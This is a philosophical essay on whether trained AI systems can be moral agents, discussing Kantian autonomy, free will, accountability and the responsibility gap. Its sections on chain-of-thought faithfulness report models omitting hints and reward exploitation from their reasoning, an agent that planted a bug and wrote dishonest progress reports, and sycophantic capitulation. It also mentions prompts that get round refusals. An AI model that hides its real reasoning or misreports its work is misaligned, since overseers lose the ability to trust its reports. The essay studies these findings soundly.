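People who take a norm seriously also accept some risk of breaking it. A driver who would never kill anyone for money accepts a minute risk of killing someone whenever she drives to work. We would doubt that the norm bound her only if she would accept a 90% risk for a large enough reward. Taking a norm seriously seems to depend on having a limit on risk that no benefit can override, and engineers can program one into a system. The system could discard every act with more than a 1% chance of breaking the norm and then choose the most beneficial of the rest.

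Sarma would class such a limit as external management of an instrument, because someone has imposed it on the optimiser. That may be a good reason not to call the system a moral agent, but it depends on where the limit comes from, not on how many scores the engineers used.

The argument also assumes that a model trained to maximise a score still maximises it when it runs, which is usually false because nothing computes the reward in ordinary use. Sarma writes that no amount of scaling lets a model escape "argmax", the rule of always taking the highest value. But in ordinary use the values are scores for possible next words, not rewards, and with the probabilities in the table the software would choose a word other than the top one a third of the time. Similarly, the game-playing program that kept running to the right wherever researchers put the coin was no longer maximising the reward it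 had been trained to maximise.

Sarma accepts the same distinction for human beings. Evolution optimised for reproduction but produced "adaptation-executors", whose mechanisms do not track reproductive success from moment to moment. A defender of language models could say that training likewise optimised for reward but produced dispositions that don't aim at it, including a disposition to refuse certain requests.

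Sarma describes a trained refusal as a strong preference and not a real boundary, because users can often get round it with a cleverly worded prompt. But people also break norms under pressure, and when they do, it counts as a violation by someone who still has the capacity to comply. To treat the two cases differently, we would need an independent way to tell who has that capacity, and Sarma concedes that no outside observer can establish that it is present.

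Some systems do maximise while they run. For example, a harness might have a model write ten answers, use another program to score them and keep the one with the highest score. The calculation about risks applies directly to such a system.

Sarma's alternative, a norm-responsive system, needs an alarm that works without inference, because a faulty system cannot reliably infer that it is faulty. The alarm would be like the reflex that pulls a hand off a hot stove. But Sarma also holds that norms apply in situations that no list of rules could anticipate. Recognising a breach in such a situation seems to take judgement, much as Kant's borrower discovers that his promise would be wrong by thinking about it.

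### Whether written reasoning drives the answer

Many tool-using models write a passage of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or call a tool. This passage is the obvious place to look for deliberation, provided the answer depends on it.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic put hints into multiple-choice questions, such as a user's opinion about the answer or the correct option hidden in the question's metadata. When a hint changed the model's answer, they checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint. Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that it did 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% of the time for DeepSeek-R1, and that chains of thought that omitted the hint tended to be longer. When models learned through reinforcement learning to exploit such hints for reward, their chains of thought mentioned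 this less than 2% of the time.

Young ran the test on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and the same six types of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. Across models, the share of influential hints mentioned ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and it depended more on the type of training than on model size. So the low figures for the 2025 models do not hold for language models in general. The results also depend on how the answers are classified. Three methods applied to the same 10,276 changed answers gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

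*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports a similar problem on ordinary questions, without artificially planted hints. A model may answer yes when asked whether one thing is bigger than another, answer yes again when the two are swapped, and give a plausible argument each time.

These studies show that a chain of thought can leave out something that affected the answer, but not that the steps it does contain have no effect. To test whether those steps affect the answer, researchers have to interfere with them. Lanham and colleagues did this in 2023 by cutting chains of thought short or adding mistakes to them, and Young reports that the effect on the answer varied substantially from task to task. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) also injects errors, and attributes much of the variation to how hard the task is.

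If the model's answer gets worse after such interference, the researchers may only have damaged something. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) therefore uses changes that each imply a particular new answer, and checks whether the model gives it. The spider experiment has the same advantage, because ants have six legs and damage alone would not explain why the model answered six.

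Gurnee and colleagues found evidence on when written steps matter by removing the ten most active word patterns at each position in the text, across a band of Sonnet 4.5's layers. At the strongest setting, the model could answer almost no questions that needed an unspoken middle step, but it did about as well as before on multiple-choice questions. It did much better on school mathematics problems when it wrote out its working than when it had to answer directly. The researchers suggest that the written steps replaced what the model would otherwise have had to keep track of internally. If so, a chain of thought drives the answer mainly when a problem is too long to solve without one. A question that comes with a hint is nearly the opposite case, because the model can copy the answer without reasoning.

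Moral questions may often be more like the hinted questions, since a model can output a verdict immediately and justify it afterwards. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between outcomes such as better animal welfare and cheaper food, then wrote the start of its response for it, using the option it had rejected. The model then argued for that option in 88% of cases. The internal pattern for the word "BUT" was strongly active at the start of the response, yet the argument that followed contained no objection.

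Another of their experiments gives more support to the idea that moral considerations can affect what a model does. The researchers trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections when someone interrupted a task to ask for them. They tested it without interruptions on 27 transcripts in which an AI agent had failed to find a software bug and planted one in the code. The model had to write a progress report, and another model rated the report's dishonesty from 0 to 1. The training lowered the average rating from 0.25 to 0.07. When the researchers removed the patterns for 176 words connected with ethics and reflection, the average rose to 0.22. Removing the same patterns from the untrained model left its average at 0.25.

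Most of the improvement therefore came through patterns linked to words such as "ethical" and "truth". This is good evidence that these patterns caused the model to write more honest reports, but weaker evidence that it weighed honesty as a reason. Training might have taught the model to associate those words with confessing. One could test this by checking whether the model still treats honesty as decisive in cases where it shouldn't, such as when a user is planning a surprise party.

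### When people misreport their reasons

People also leave out influences when they explain their choices. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers to pick the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but the shoppers tended to choose the one on the far right. When asked why, they talked about the quality of the stockings, and nearly all of them denied that the position could have affected their choice. Much as in the hint experiments, something affected the choice and the explanation omitted it.

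Dehaene and colleagues cite a related finding, choice blindness, from a 2005 study by Johansson and colleagues. People chose the more attractive of two faces, the experimenters secretly handed them the other photograph, and many then explained why they had preferred it. Dehaene and colleagues think people have insight into their own thinking, but mostly when it is slow and step-by-step. Picking stockings doesn't involve that kind of thinking, and nobody concluded from the stocking experiment that the shoppers were unable to deliberate about a decision such as a mortgage.

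So an inaccurate explanation is not enough to show that a language model doesn't deliberate. How the model responds when someone points out the influence matters more. A shopper who learns about the effect of position can look at the stockings again and try to correct for it.

*Position* (2026) describes how to test a model for something similar by changing the factor given as decisive in its chain of thought and checking whether its answer changes accordingly. Suppose a language model recommends refusing a loan because of a missed payment. The lender could add the bank's letter admitting its mistake and run the model again. If the model still recommends a refusal but now cites the applicant's income, the missed payment probably did not determine its first answer. If it recommends the loan, it has at least responded to the correction, which the credit-scoring model could not do.

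A loan officer could go further and ask whether one missed payment is ever a fair reason to refuse somebody a loan. If she concluded that it wasn't, she might argue with her manager about the policy, and she would read the next file differently. A language model can also produce an argument against the policy, but the argument won't affect how the model handles the next application unless someone stores it or changes the instructions.

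## Freedom and the source of a machine's ends

A loan officer who thinks her bank's policy is unfair can decide to pursue a different aim from the one her manager gave her. The credit-scoring model predicts defaults because the lender wanted to predict defaults, and it has no way of asking whether that was a good thing to want. Many followers of Kant think this rules out moral agency for any trained system, however well it reasons. Their argument has roughly this form:

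1. A moral agent must be autonomous, meaning that it acts on laws it gives itself.
2. Other people set a trained system's ends, by choosing what its training rewards and what instructions it receives.
3. A being whose ends other people have set does not act on laws it gives itself.
4. A trained system is therefore heteronomous, and so it is not a moral agent.

Engineers also call their machines autonomous, but usually in another sense. *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes weak autonomy, the ability to choose the means to a goal set from outside, from strong autonomy, the ability to define one's own goals and values. A tool-using language model that works out how to free up disk space has weak autonomy. The argument depends on a stronger kind, and Kant's notion requires more than choosing one's own goals. A man who lives entirely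 for good food may have chosen that goal himself, but Kant would still call his principles heteronomous, because they depend on what he happens to enjoy.

### Why the ends count as foreign

Defenders of this argument give different reasons for it. Manna and Nath argue that programmers write commands they expect to please the machine's users, so the machine follows hypothetical imperatives whose end is the users' happiness. Even if somebody encoded the categorical imperative, they add, it would become a hypothetical one, because the machine would follow it as a means to its programmed goals.

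This describes some language models fairly well, since the reward in training often comes from human ratings of their answers. But a thing's own purpose can differ from the purpose someone had in making or choosing it. A shop may hire an honest cashier because theft is expensive, while she may be honest because she thinks stealing is wrong.

Lisa Benossi and Sven Bernecker, in a chapter of Kim and Schönecker's *Kant and Artificial Intelligence*, use a less demanding idea of autonomy taken from Pauline Kleingeld and Marcus Willaschek. On this reading, people don't have to create the moral law, but their own reason must make it binding on them. Benossi and Bernecker argue that a robot could not create its own law, because whether engineers programmed the law or the robot learned it, it would come from an "alien hand". They add that a robot could not make the law binding on itself either. The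 second claim matters more because it does not depend on where the law came from, but they give little argument for it beyond saying that robots seem unable to do this.

Chakraborty and Bhuyan (2023) argue in *Can artificial intelligence be a Kantian moral agent?* that an AI system has no will because it has no inclinations, and so never has to choose between them and the moral law. On their account, an autonomous person feels drawn towards what she wants, sees that the moral law forbids it and chooses to follow the law. They quote Ryan Tonkens, who similarly argues that, for Kant, human beings are moral agents only because they can give in to temptation.

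Kant connects duty with temptation, but he thinks the moral law also applies to a perfectly good will, which feels no temptation and so needs no "ought". And machines may have conflicts of their own. Benossi and Bernecker give the example of a self-driving car whose rule to protect human life may conflict with a lower-level rule to keep the passengers comfortable. They compare such lower-level rules to instincts, and think that a robot with a will would be more like a human being than like a perfectly good will.

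### Testing maxims and having them

A machine might be able to work out which maxims are permissible even if it has none of its own, just as tax software can check whether a return is lawful without owing any tax. Powers (2006) proposed in *Prospects for a Kantian Machine* that a computer could apply Kant's universal law test in this way. He was optimistic because deriving duties from Kant's rule "requires no special moral or intellectual intuition" (quoted in Chakraborty and Bhuyan). Chakraborty and Bhuyan count a machine's lack of temptation against it, but Powers considered it an advantage, because a machine that has worked out what it ought to do will then do it.

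Powers considers three views of how the test might work. On the simplest view, the program deduces what to do directly from the facts and checks the maxim for consistency. The second uses nonmonotonic logic, which lets a program withdraw a conclusion when it receives new information. For example, it might assume that a promise will get somebody a loan, then drop that assumption when told that the lender no longer trusts anyone. The third treats moral deliberation like belief revision, so the program would have to fit a new maxim into a coherent set.

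The consistency check may not be very useful on its own. Powers himself worried in *Deontological Machine Ethics* that it might forbid only obviously contradictory maxims. The maxim of Kant's false promiser, for example, leads to a contradiction only when combined with facts about how lenders behave.

Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, sets out a logic that includes such facts. In this logic, a maxim M of an agent a is permissible under the following condition:

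Perm(M) ⇔ Γ, Wills(a, UL(M)) ∧ Wills(a, M) ⊬ ⊥

Γ is the set of background facts, UL(M) is the maxim turned into a universal law, and ⊬ ⊥ means that no contradiction follows. In other words, the agent must be able to will that everyone acts on the maxim while acting on it herself.

In one of Olson's cases, Karli plans to murder Jan, the other candidate for a job, in order to get the job and hold it securely. The logic needs two background facts:

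- Murdering a rival gets someone a secure job only if nobody murders her.
- Somebody else wants to hold this job securely in Karli's place.

The universal law is that everyone who wants to hold a job securely in place of another candidate murders that candidate. Under this law, the other person who wants the job will murder Karli, so murdering Jan will not give Karli a secure job. A rational person who acts for a purpose must see her act as a way of achieving it. Karli would therefore have to will both that the murder gets her a secure job and that it does not, so her maxim is impermissible.

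The purpose affects the result. If Karli is a surgeon who cuts into Jan, with her consent, to save her life, the maxim passes, because surgery would still save lives if every surgeon did this. A simpler program with a rule against causing harm would need a separate exception for surgery.

Olson's proof about false promises is less convincing. It assumes that people believe promises to repay only if nobody in their world makes false ones. On that assumption, Karli's own lie would be enough to stop Jan believing her, and the proof would work without any universal law. Olson acknowledges that promising survives occasional breaches, and that the logic would need to express words such as "few" and "most" to allow for this. The duty to help others is also odd. Olson starts from the maxim of never helping anyone in order to have time for leisure, and derives a duty to help somebody in order to have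 time for leisure, which is hardly what Kant meant by acting from duty.

People also have to supply the maxims, and Olson admits that the murder might pass the test if they described it as destroying a collection of cells. A language model could probably write a better description, and engineers could have the harness block any tool call whose maxim failed, so that the whole system tested maxims before it acted. But a maxim belongs to an agent only if she acts on it. A clerk may write "to protect the customer" on every refusal when he is really refusing people so he can go home early. Similarly, the description attached to a tool call may have nothing to do with why the system made the call.

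### Whether building a Kantian agent would be wrong

Engineers who built a machine with maxims of its own might violate Kant's ethics by building it. Tonkens raised this problem in *A Challenge for Machine Ethics* (2009). A Kantian agent must be free and rational, which makes it an end in itself, but the engineers would have made it to serve other people's purposes. The machine could apply the categorical imperative to its makers and conclude that they had acted wrongly.

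Parents sometimes have children for reasons of their own too, such as wanting someone to take over the farm. Kant forbids treating a person merely as a means, but these parents don't do that if they let the child choose another career. So building a Kantian agent need not be wrong if its builders would let it refuse the work they had in mind, though few companies would spend much money on those terms.

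Benossi and Bernecker illustrate the conflict with robots that people want to be able to sacrifice to save human lives. Nobody would be entitled to sacrifice such a robot if it had moral personality. They think it is therefore permissible to prevent robots from ever becoming moral agents, although it is not permissible to do this to a child, because a robot lacks even the beginnings of practical reason and we would not be stunting anything in it. This argument would not help us decide what to do with a machine that had already begun to develop practical reason.

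### Moral feeling

Dieter Schönecker's objection to artificial moral agents does not depend on who sets their ends. In his chapter of *Kant and Artificial Intelligence*, he accepts that a computer may be able to run the universal law test, and so work out what the moral law requires. But he argues that it cannot grasp that the law is binding, because human beings grasp this through a feeling, and computers have no feelings. In a note to the *Groundwork* (4:401), Kant writes that what I immediately recognise as a law for me, I recognise with respect. For Schönecker, this feeling of respect is how people come to know that the law binds them, not what makes the law valid.

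Schönecker bases the claim about computers on Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. When she leaves the room and sees something red, she seems to learn what it is like to see red. He concludes that someone could know everything physical about a mental state and still not know how it feels. He then says that we can know everything about how a computer works, and that there is nothing it is like to be one.

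The example does not support that last step. A complete physical description of Mary's brain would also leave out what red looks like to her, even though she sees it. If Jackson is right, we cannot tell from a physical description whether a brain or a computer has feelings. Computers may well feel nothing, but we would need some other reason to think so.

The argument also has to fit with Kant's claim that the moral law holds for all rational beings. Manna and Nath quote a passage from the *Critique of Practical Reason* (5:32) that applies the law to every finite being with reason and will, and even to God. At 5:76 Kant adds that a being without sensibility could not have respect for the law, because nothing in it would obstruct reason. A being therefore needs feeling to experience the moral law as a duty, but not to be subject to it.

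Schönecker can accept this, since his claim is about beings who sometimes fail to do what reason recommends. But then his argument applies to machines only if they are beings of that kind. If Chakraborty and Bhuyan are right that machines have no inclinations, a machine with practical reason would not need to feel respect. This does not make a thermostat morally perfect, since it has no will. But we first have to settle whether a machine has practical reason, and we cannot do that by pointing to its lack of feelings. Schönecker also mentions a quicker argument, that practical reason is free while the laws of physics determine what a computer does.

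### Free will at the level of agency

Brains obey the laws of physics too, so this quicker argument works only if human freedom is something beyond what brains do. Kant believed that it is. Almost 60% of professional philosophers in a recent survey held instead that free will is compatible with determinism, according to List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*. List proposes that anything has free will, whether it is a person or a machine, if it meets these conditions:

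- Intentional agency: it acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- Alternative possibilities: it has more than one course of action open to it.
- Causal control: its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

List tests whether a system meets these conditions by asking whether we have good explanatory reasons to describe it as meeting them. He borrows the method from Dennett's intentional stance, but he treats a successful explanation as evidence that the system really has these capacities, just as our success in explaining things by gravity is evidence that gravity exists.

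The condition about alternatives looks hard for a computer to meet. Suppose a language model always outputs the highest-scoring word, so that its complete state, down to the last number, fixes what comes next. List replies that we don't describe choices at that level of detail. To explain what the model does as an agent, we might say that it has the goal of freeing up disk space and takes a folder to contain duplicates. A great many complete states fit this description. Suppose there were only four, that m₁ and m₂ led the model to ask the user a question, and that m₃ and m₄ led it to delete the folder:

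| What we take as given | What can happen next |
|---|---|
| The complete state is m₃ | Delete |
| The complete state is one of m₁, m₂, m₃ and m₄ | Ask or delete |

At the level of the computer's circuits, the system in state m₃ could only delete the folder, but at the level of its goals and beliefs, it could also have asked. List thinks the second sense of "could" is the one that matters for free will, because we find choice only at that level.

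One could object that this only measures how much a description leaves out. A weather forecast leaves out nearly everything about the air, so it can leave open whether a front will bring rain, but the front has no choice. List can answer that a weather front is not an intentional agent, so its possibilities are not options for it. This answer is consistent, but it probably won't satisfy someone who wants to know whether this system, in the exact state it was in, could have asked before deleting her photographs. It wouldn't have satisfied Kant either, because he would have thought such a system still had only the freedom of a turnspit.

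Some philosophers think people can be responsible for what they do even if they had no alternative. Benossi and Bernecker retell an example by Harry Frankfurt. Black wants Jones to kill Smith, and has a device that will make Jones decide to do it if Jones seems about to decide otherwise. Jones decides to kill Smith on his own, so Black never uses the device. Jones could not have avoided killing Smith, but most people would still hold him responsible. If Frankfurt is right, Manna and Nath can't show that a machine isn't responsible just by pointing out that it can only do what its program determines.

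Causal control requires that the system would not have acted without the mental state, and that with it, the system would have acted the same way in similar circumstances. List's example is a committee member who raises his arm because he intends to vote yes. Without that intention he would have kept his arm down, but he would still have raised it despite many small differences in his brain. Some evidence suggests that language models have this type of control. For instance, when researchers swapped a model's internal patterns for "repeat" and "switch", its choice reversed.

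List does not want to ascribe free will to a thermostat or a chess computer. We can describe both as choosing, but we can explain them just as well, and more simply, without mentioning choice. The same reasoning should rule out the credit-scoring model, because its formula explains its estimates completely. With a very complex system, it may be practically impossible to explain what it does without mentioning goals. But that depends on the tools researchers have, and it would be strange if a system lost its free will because somebody invented a better way of examining it. List could say that the discovery would show that the system never had free will, but then our present judgements about complex systems are provisional.

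List also discusses an objection based on Sven Nyholm's view that machines act only in collaboration with the people who start and supervise them. A language model does nothing until somebody prompts it. List compares this to an animal in hibernation, whose agency is inactive for part of the year but real when it wakes up. This is a reasonable reply about when a system acts, but it doesn't settle whose ends the system acts for.

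Frank Martela went further in a 2025 paper, arguing that some existing agents built on language models already have what he calls functional free will. One of his examples is Voyager, a program that plays the video game Minecraft, decides what to attempt next and writes code to do it. Voyager's developers gave it the general aim of discovering as many different things as possible, so it chose its own tasks but not its general aim. List describes Martela's approach as broadly consistent with his own, but List aims to provide a test and does not claim that current systems pass it. He also objects to Martela's distinction between functional and physical free will. For List, free will exists only at the level of agency, and calling it functional might suggest that there is a fuller, physical kind that machines lack.

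Free will in this sense isn't enough for moral agency. List thinks great apes probably have it, but he does not hold them morally responsible, because they largely lack the capacity for moral thought. A machine could therefore meet all his conditions for free will and still be incapable of moral wrongdoing.

### Upbringing, manipulation and training

The claim that a being isn't autonomous if others set its ends also casts doubt on human autonomy. Nobody chooses her parents, her first language or her earliest ideas of right and wrong. List observes that a judge does not ask whether the defendant controlled the whole process that formed his character, because if the law required such control, nobody could be legally responsible for anything.

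Kant's own account of heteronomy avoids this problem because it concerns why a person follows a principle, not who taught it to her. A woman who learned from her mother not to lie may now see for herself why lying is wrong. Anyone who applies the heteronomy objection to machines but not to her has to show that a machine could never come to hold its principles in this way. *Artificial Persons* (2026) argues that a machine could. It accepts that training inevitably inclines a language model towards certain values, but holds that a system exercises autonomy if it can state its ends, defend them and revise them on reasonable grounds.

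Philosophers who write about free will have tested similar ideas on people whom somebody has manipulated. In *Living Without Free Will* (2001), Derk Pereboom describes a man called Plum, who kills a woman called White for selfish reasons. Plum acts on his own desires and can respond to reasons, but Pereboom tells the story of how he came to be selfish in four ways:

- Neuroscientists control his thoughts directly throughout his life.
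- Neuroscientists programmed him at the beginning of his life to reason selfishly, and then left him alone.
- His family and community trained him strictly to reason selfishly when he was too young to resist.
- He had an ordinary upbringing, in a world where earlier causes determine everything that happens.

Pereboom expects us to agree that Plum isn't responsible if neuroscientists control his thoughts. He sees no relevant difference between each version of the case and the next, so he concludes that Plum isn't responsible after an ordinary upbringing either. Michael McKenna replied in 2008 that we can reason in the other direction. If we are confident that the ordinary Plum is responsible, and nothing relevant changes, then the manipulated Plum is responsible too.

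Training a language model resembles the neuroscientists' programming in some respects and an upbringing in the strict community in others. If Pereboom is right, a model's training would excuse what it does, but people's upbringing would excuse them too. If McKenna is right, training does not excuse a model that otherwise meets the conditions for responsibility. On both views, the origin of a machine's ends does not set it apart from a person.

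Alfred Mele thinks that whether people are autonomous can depend on how they acquired their values. In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), he describes two equally talented philosophers, Ann, who works all the time because she has come to value it, and Beth, who has other interests. Their dean wants more publications and hires brainwashers, who secretly replace Beth's values with copies of Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann and enjoys it as much. Mele holds that only Ann works autonomously, because the brainwashing bypassed Beth's capacity to assess and change her values.

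This lets us distinguish manipulation from education. A good teacher gives reasons, and the student can reject them. Much of early upbringing isn't like that, since parents praise a toddler for sharing long before she can understand why she should. But a toddler has few values for them to override, and the praise helps her learn to judge for herself.

The first stage of a language model's training is more like the toddler's situation than Beth's, because the parameters start out arbitrary and there are no values to replace. Later stages may be more like Beth's. Suppose a model refuses a certain kind of request, and its developers reward it for complying until it stops refusing. If the refusals expressed values, the developers have replaced those values without giving the model a reason. Even if the model wrote out its reasons for refusing during this training, a low reward would make that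 answer less probable whether or not the reasons were good.

But bypassing can't be the whole explanation. In *Free Will and Luck* (2006), Mele imagines a goddess, Diana, who designs a human embryo so that the man it becomes, Ernie, will perform a particular act thirty years later. Diana bypasses nothing, because Ernie does not exist yet when she does her work. Many people still hesitate to blame him, apparently because she planned the act. Developers seldom plan a single act. They are more like parents who hope to raise an honest child, and the results often surprise them too.

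What happens after training may matter more than whether anyone planned the outcome. A man whose parents taught him to despise foreigners may befriend some, decide his parents were wrong and live differently. A language model can also criticise the values its developers chose, and defend the criticism when a user objects. But its developers decide whether the criticism has any effect on later conversations, and they can train the model to stop making it.

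*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) makes this kind of control the test of autonomy. It counts an agent as autonomous if nobody retains authority over its behaviour, wherever its goals came from. By this definition, a self-driving car is not autonomous if its owner sets the destination and can override the trip. The definition explains one difference between children and trained systems, since parents normally lose their authority when a child grows up, while developers normally keep theirs. But it does not capture what Kant meant by autonomy. A program that kept running after its developers had gone out of business might have nobody in authority over it and still be unable to ask whether its goals were worth pursuing.

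## Accountability and who can answer for an act

A program may harm someone after its developers have gone out of business, and that person will want to know who has to answer for it. The word "responsible" is little help, because people use it for several relations between a person and a harm.

Suppose a nurse harms a patient by giving the wrong drug. She has caused the harm, whatever the explanation. She is also answerable for it, meaning it makes sense to ask for her reasons. She might say that the label on the bottle named the right drug, and if someone at the pharmacy had mixed up the labels, she is not to blame. If she never looked at the label, she is accountable too, meaning others may fairly blame her and perhaps punish her. David Shoemaker drew related distinctions in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011).

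Someone can be answerable for an act but hardly accountable for it. A six-year-old who hits her brother can usually say why, but nobody would take her to court. Someone can also answer for another person's act, as a government minister does when she explains to parliament what her officials did without telling her.

A thermostat that fails on a freezing night can cause a burst pipe, but it has no reasons for failing that anyone could ask about. A credit-scoring model can cause a lender to refuse someone credit, but in the United States the lender must give specific reasons if the applicant asks. So the lender answers for the refusal, even though a model produced the estimate behind it. A language model that uses tools is harder to classify because it can output a reason for deleting someone's photographs, though not necessarily the real one. Whether anyone could also hold it accountable depends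 on what blame is.

### Resentment and the demand behind it

In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), the philosopher P. F. Strawson started from how people feel about the way others treat them. If a stranger treads on a woman's hand, it hurts equally whether he slipped or acted out of contempt, but she will resent it only in the second case. Strawson called resentment, gratitude, hurt feelings and forgiveness "reactive attitudes" because they are reactions to the good or ill will that people show us. Indignation is resentment on someone else's behalf, and guilt is what we feel when the ill will was our own.

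Sometimes we drop these attitudes because the act did not show what it seemed to. Perhaps the stranger didn't see her hand, or somebody pushed him. She then stops resenting him for this act but still regards him as a person she could resent. At other times we learn something about the person himself, for instance that he is a small child or has a severe mental illness. Strawson thought that we then tend to take the "objective attitude", and see him as someone to be "managed or handled or cured or trained". We may still pity or fear him, or even love him in a way, but we don't quarrel with him.

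When a language model deletes things it shouldn't, its developers change its training or take away the tool, and presumably nobody at the company feels that the model owes them an apology. Users are less consistent, and many have shouted at a chatbot.

Strawson believed that human beings could not give up reactive attitudes such as resentment altogether, and that the practice as a whole needs no outside justification. But he also thought that particular cases of resentment can be mistaken, as when someone resents a stranger who turns out to have slipped. Widespread resentment of a machine would therefore not be enough to make it accountable, because everyone who resented it could be mistaken, as they would be if they resented a printer.

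Stephen Darwall developed part of this idea in *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006). In his example, a man is standing on a woman's foot. She could point out that she is in pain and that pain is bad, which gives anyone who can end it a reason to do so. Or she could tell him to get off. She would then be claiming the authority to demand it, and assuming that he can recognise that authority and move because of it. Darwall thinks blame always contains a demand like this, even when it comes too late for anyone to comply. Blame therefore makes sense only towards a being that could accept the demand and make it of itself, as people do when they feel guilty.

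On this view, the usefulness of blame is not a reason to think someone deserves it. If resenting the weather improved it, farmers would have a motive to resent it, but the weather still wouldn't have wronged them.

Darwall's requirement is hard to apply even to some humans. Some psychopaths know which acts other people call wrong but do not seem to care, and philosophers disagree about whether it makes sense to blame them. A language model might be similar, since it can list the objections to deleting someone's photographs without any of them mattering to it.

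If a user tells a language model that it had no business deleting her photographs, it will probably output an apology and offer to look for a backup. But a being that recognises legitimate demands should also be able to reject illegitimate ones, and language models have often done badly at this. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues (2023) had models answer questions and then suggested that the answers were wrong. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of the questions. Anthropic has replaced that model many times since, and a newer one may well defend a correct answer. Even then, it might only be reporting that its answer was correct, which a calculator can do without recognising anyone's authority.

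### Punishment and feeling

Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that a machine cannot be responsible for a war crime because nobody could punish it for one. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly signalled their surrender, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft would sometimes choose its own targets, and the officer who sent it out did not choose this one, so Sparrow thinks it would be unfair to blame either of them. The army could dismantle the aircraft or rewrite its software, but Sparrow holds that this would not be punishment, because only a being that can suffer can be punished. He concludes that armies should not use such weapons, since a just war requires that somebody can be responsible for the deaths.

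In *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, Kenneth Einar Himma (2009) reaches a similar conclusion about machines in general. On his account, a moral agent has to choose freely, deliberate, and understand and apply moral rules. He argues that this requires consciousness, and that it makes no sense to praise or punish something that experiences nothing. He does not rule out a conscious machine, but points out that it would be hard to tell whether we had built one.

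Carissa Véliz (2021) gives a further reason in *Moral Zombies*. In philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person but has no experiences. Véliz argues that algorithms resemble moral zombies, which behave just like moral agents but feel nothing. In her view, a being must have felt pain to understand what it means to inflict it, and an algorithm's values could only be items on a list, each with a numerical weight. She concludes that something that feels nothing cannot value anything, and so cannot act for moral reasons.

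Véliz's argument is most convincing about cruelty. Someone who had never suffered might know that people object to torture and still miss what is bad about it. But many wrongs cause no pain. A trustee who steals from a fund and is never found out wrongs its owners, and a son who breaks a promise to his dead father wrongs him, although none of the victims feels anything as a result. Véliz could reply that only a being with feelings can care about trust or promises. Functionalists will not accept this, because they explain caring by what a mental state does.

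Sparrow's argument needs some version of Véliz's or Himma's claim. A murderer who dies before his trial escapes punishment, but he was still guilty. Sparrow can reply that the murderer was at least the kind of being that can be punished. But that reply leaves open why accountability should require the capacity to suffer, and our inability to punish a machine does not explain it.

Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, base a less demanding requirement on how institutions work. A government department can control its staff because they want to be promoted and to stay out of prison. Strictly speaking, the department only needs staff who respond to penalties, although Schmitz and Bryson attribute this responsiveness partly to people's capacity for conscious suffering.

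A machine can respond to penalties in a sense, since developers can give it a low reward for harmful answers during training. But a driver who gets a speeding ticket can take it into account the next time she is late, or argue in court that the camera was faulty, whereas a low reward gives the model nothing to consider or dispute. It changes the model's parameters directly, as a brain operation might change a driver's character. Training a model is therefore closer to treating it with Strawson's objective attitude than to punishing it.

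Blame may not require suffering, though. T. M. Scanlon argued in *Moral Dimensions* (2008) that to blame someone is to judge that his attitudes have damaged your relationship with him, and to change how you treat him accordingly. If a friend repeats your secrets, you stop confiding in him, whether or not you also feel resentment. People can respond to a language model in a partly similar way, by correcting it and withdrawing trust from it. The woman who lost her photographs might warn other users about the model and revoke its permission to delete files, which would protect people and also acknowledge that the loss should not have happened. Floridi and Sanders would call a machine accountable on such grounds without calling it responsible.

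But withdrawing trust from a friend is not quite the same as no longer relying on a machine. Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) explains the difference with the example of Kant, whose neighbours could use his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed their trust. A user who gives up on an unreliable language model seems to be in the neighbours' position. She could withdraw trust from it as she would from a friend only if it had had some attitude towards her that she could object to.

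### The responsibility gap

If the machine is not accountable, people usually look for a human being who is. Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that sometimes there won't be one. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can know how it will behave and can control it.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody meets this condition. If the operator ignores the manual, he is responsible for the result. If he follows it and the machine still hurts someone, the manufacturer is.
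3. A learning machine acts on rules that it derives from data and may go on changing in use, so neither its manufacturer nor its operator can fully predict or control it.
4. Neither of them is therefore responsible for what it does as a result of learning.
5. The machine is not responsible either, because it is not a moral agent.
6. So nobody is responsible, although the harm looks like one that somebody should answer for.

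Matthias thought that society would have to stop using such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or find a way to deal with the gap.

The first step is too strict if it requires people to be able to predict each act. Nobody can predict when a dog will bite, but an owner who lets an aggressive dog run loose in a playground is to blame if it does, because she took a risk she knew about. Similarly, a lender cannot say in advance which applicants its model will misjudge, but it knows there will be some. It can test the model on old files, review a sample of the refusals and let applicants appeal.

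The third step is also less true of many present systems than of the ones Matthias had in mind. A model's parameters normally stay fixed in use, so developers can test the same model they release. They still can't test it in every situation it will encounter, and a model that uses tools can encounter a great many.

Another answer, which Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2015), is that a sufficiently senior person could agree in advance to take responsibility for whatever an autonomous weapon does. If nobody were willing to, the army would have a good reason not to use the weapon.

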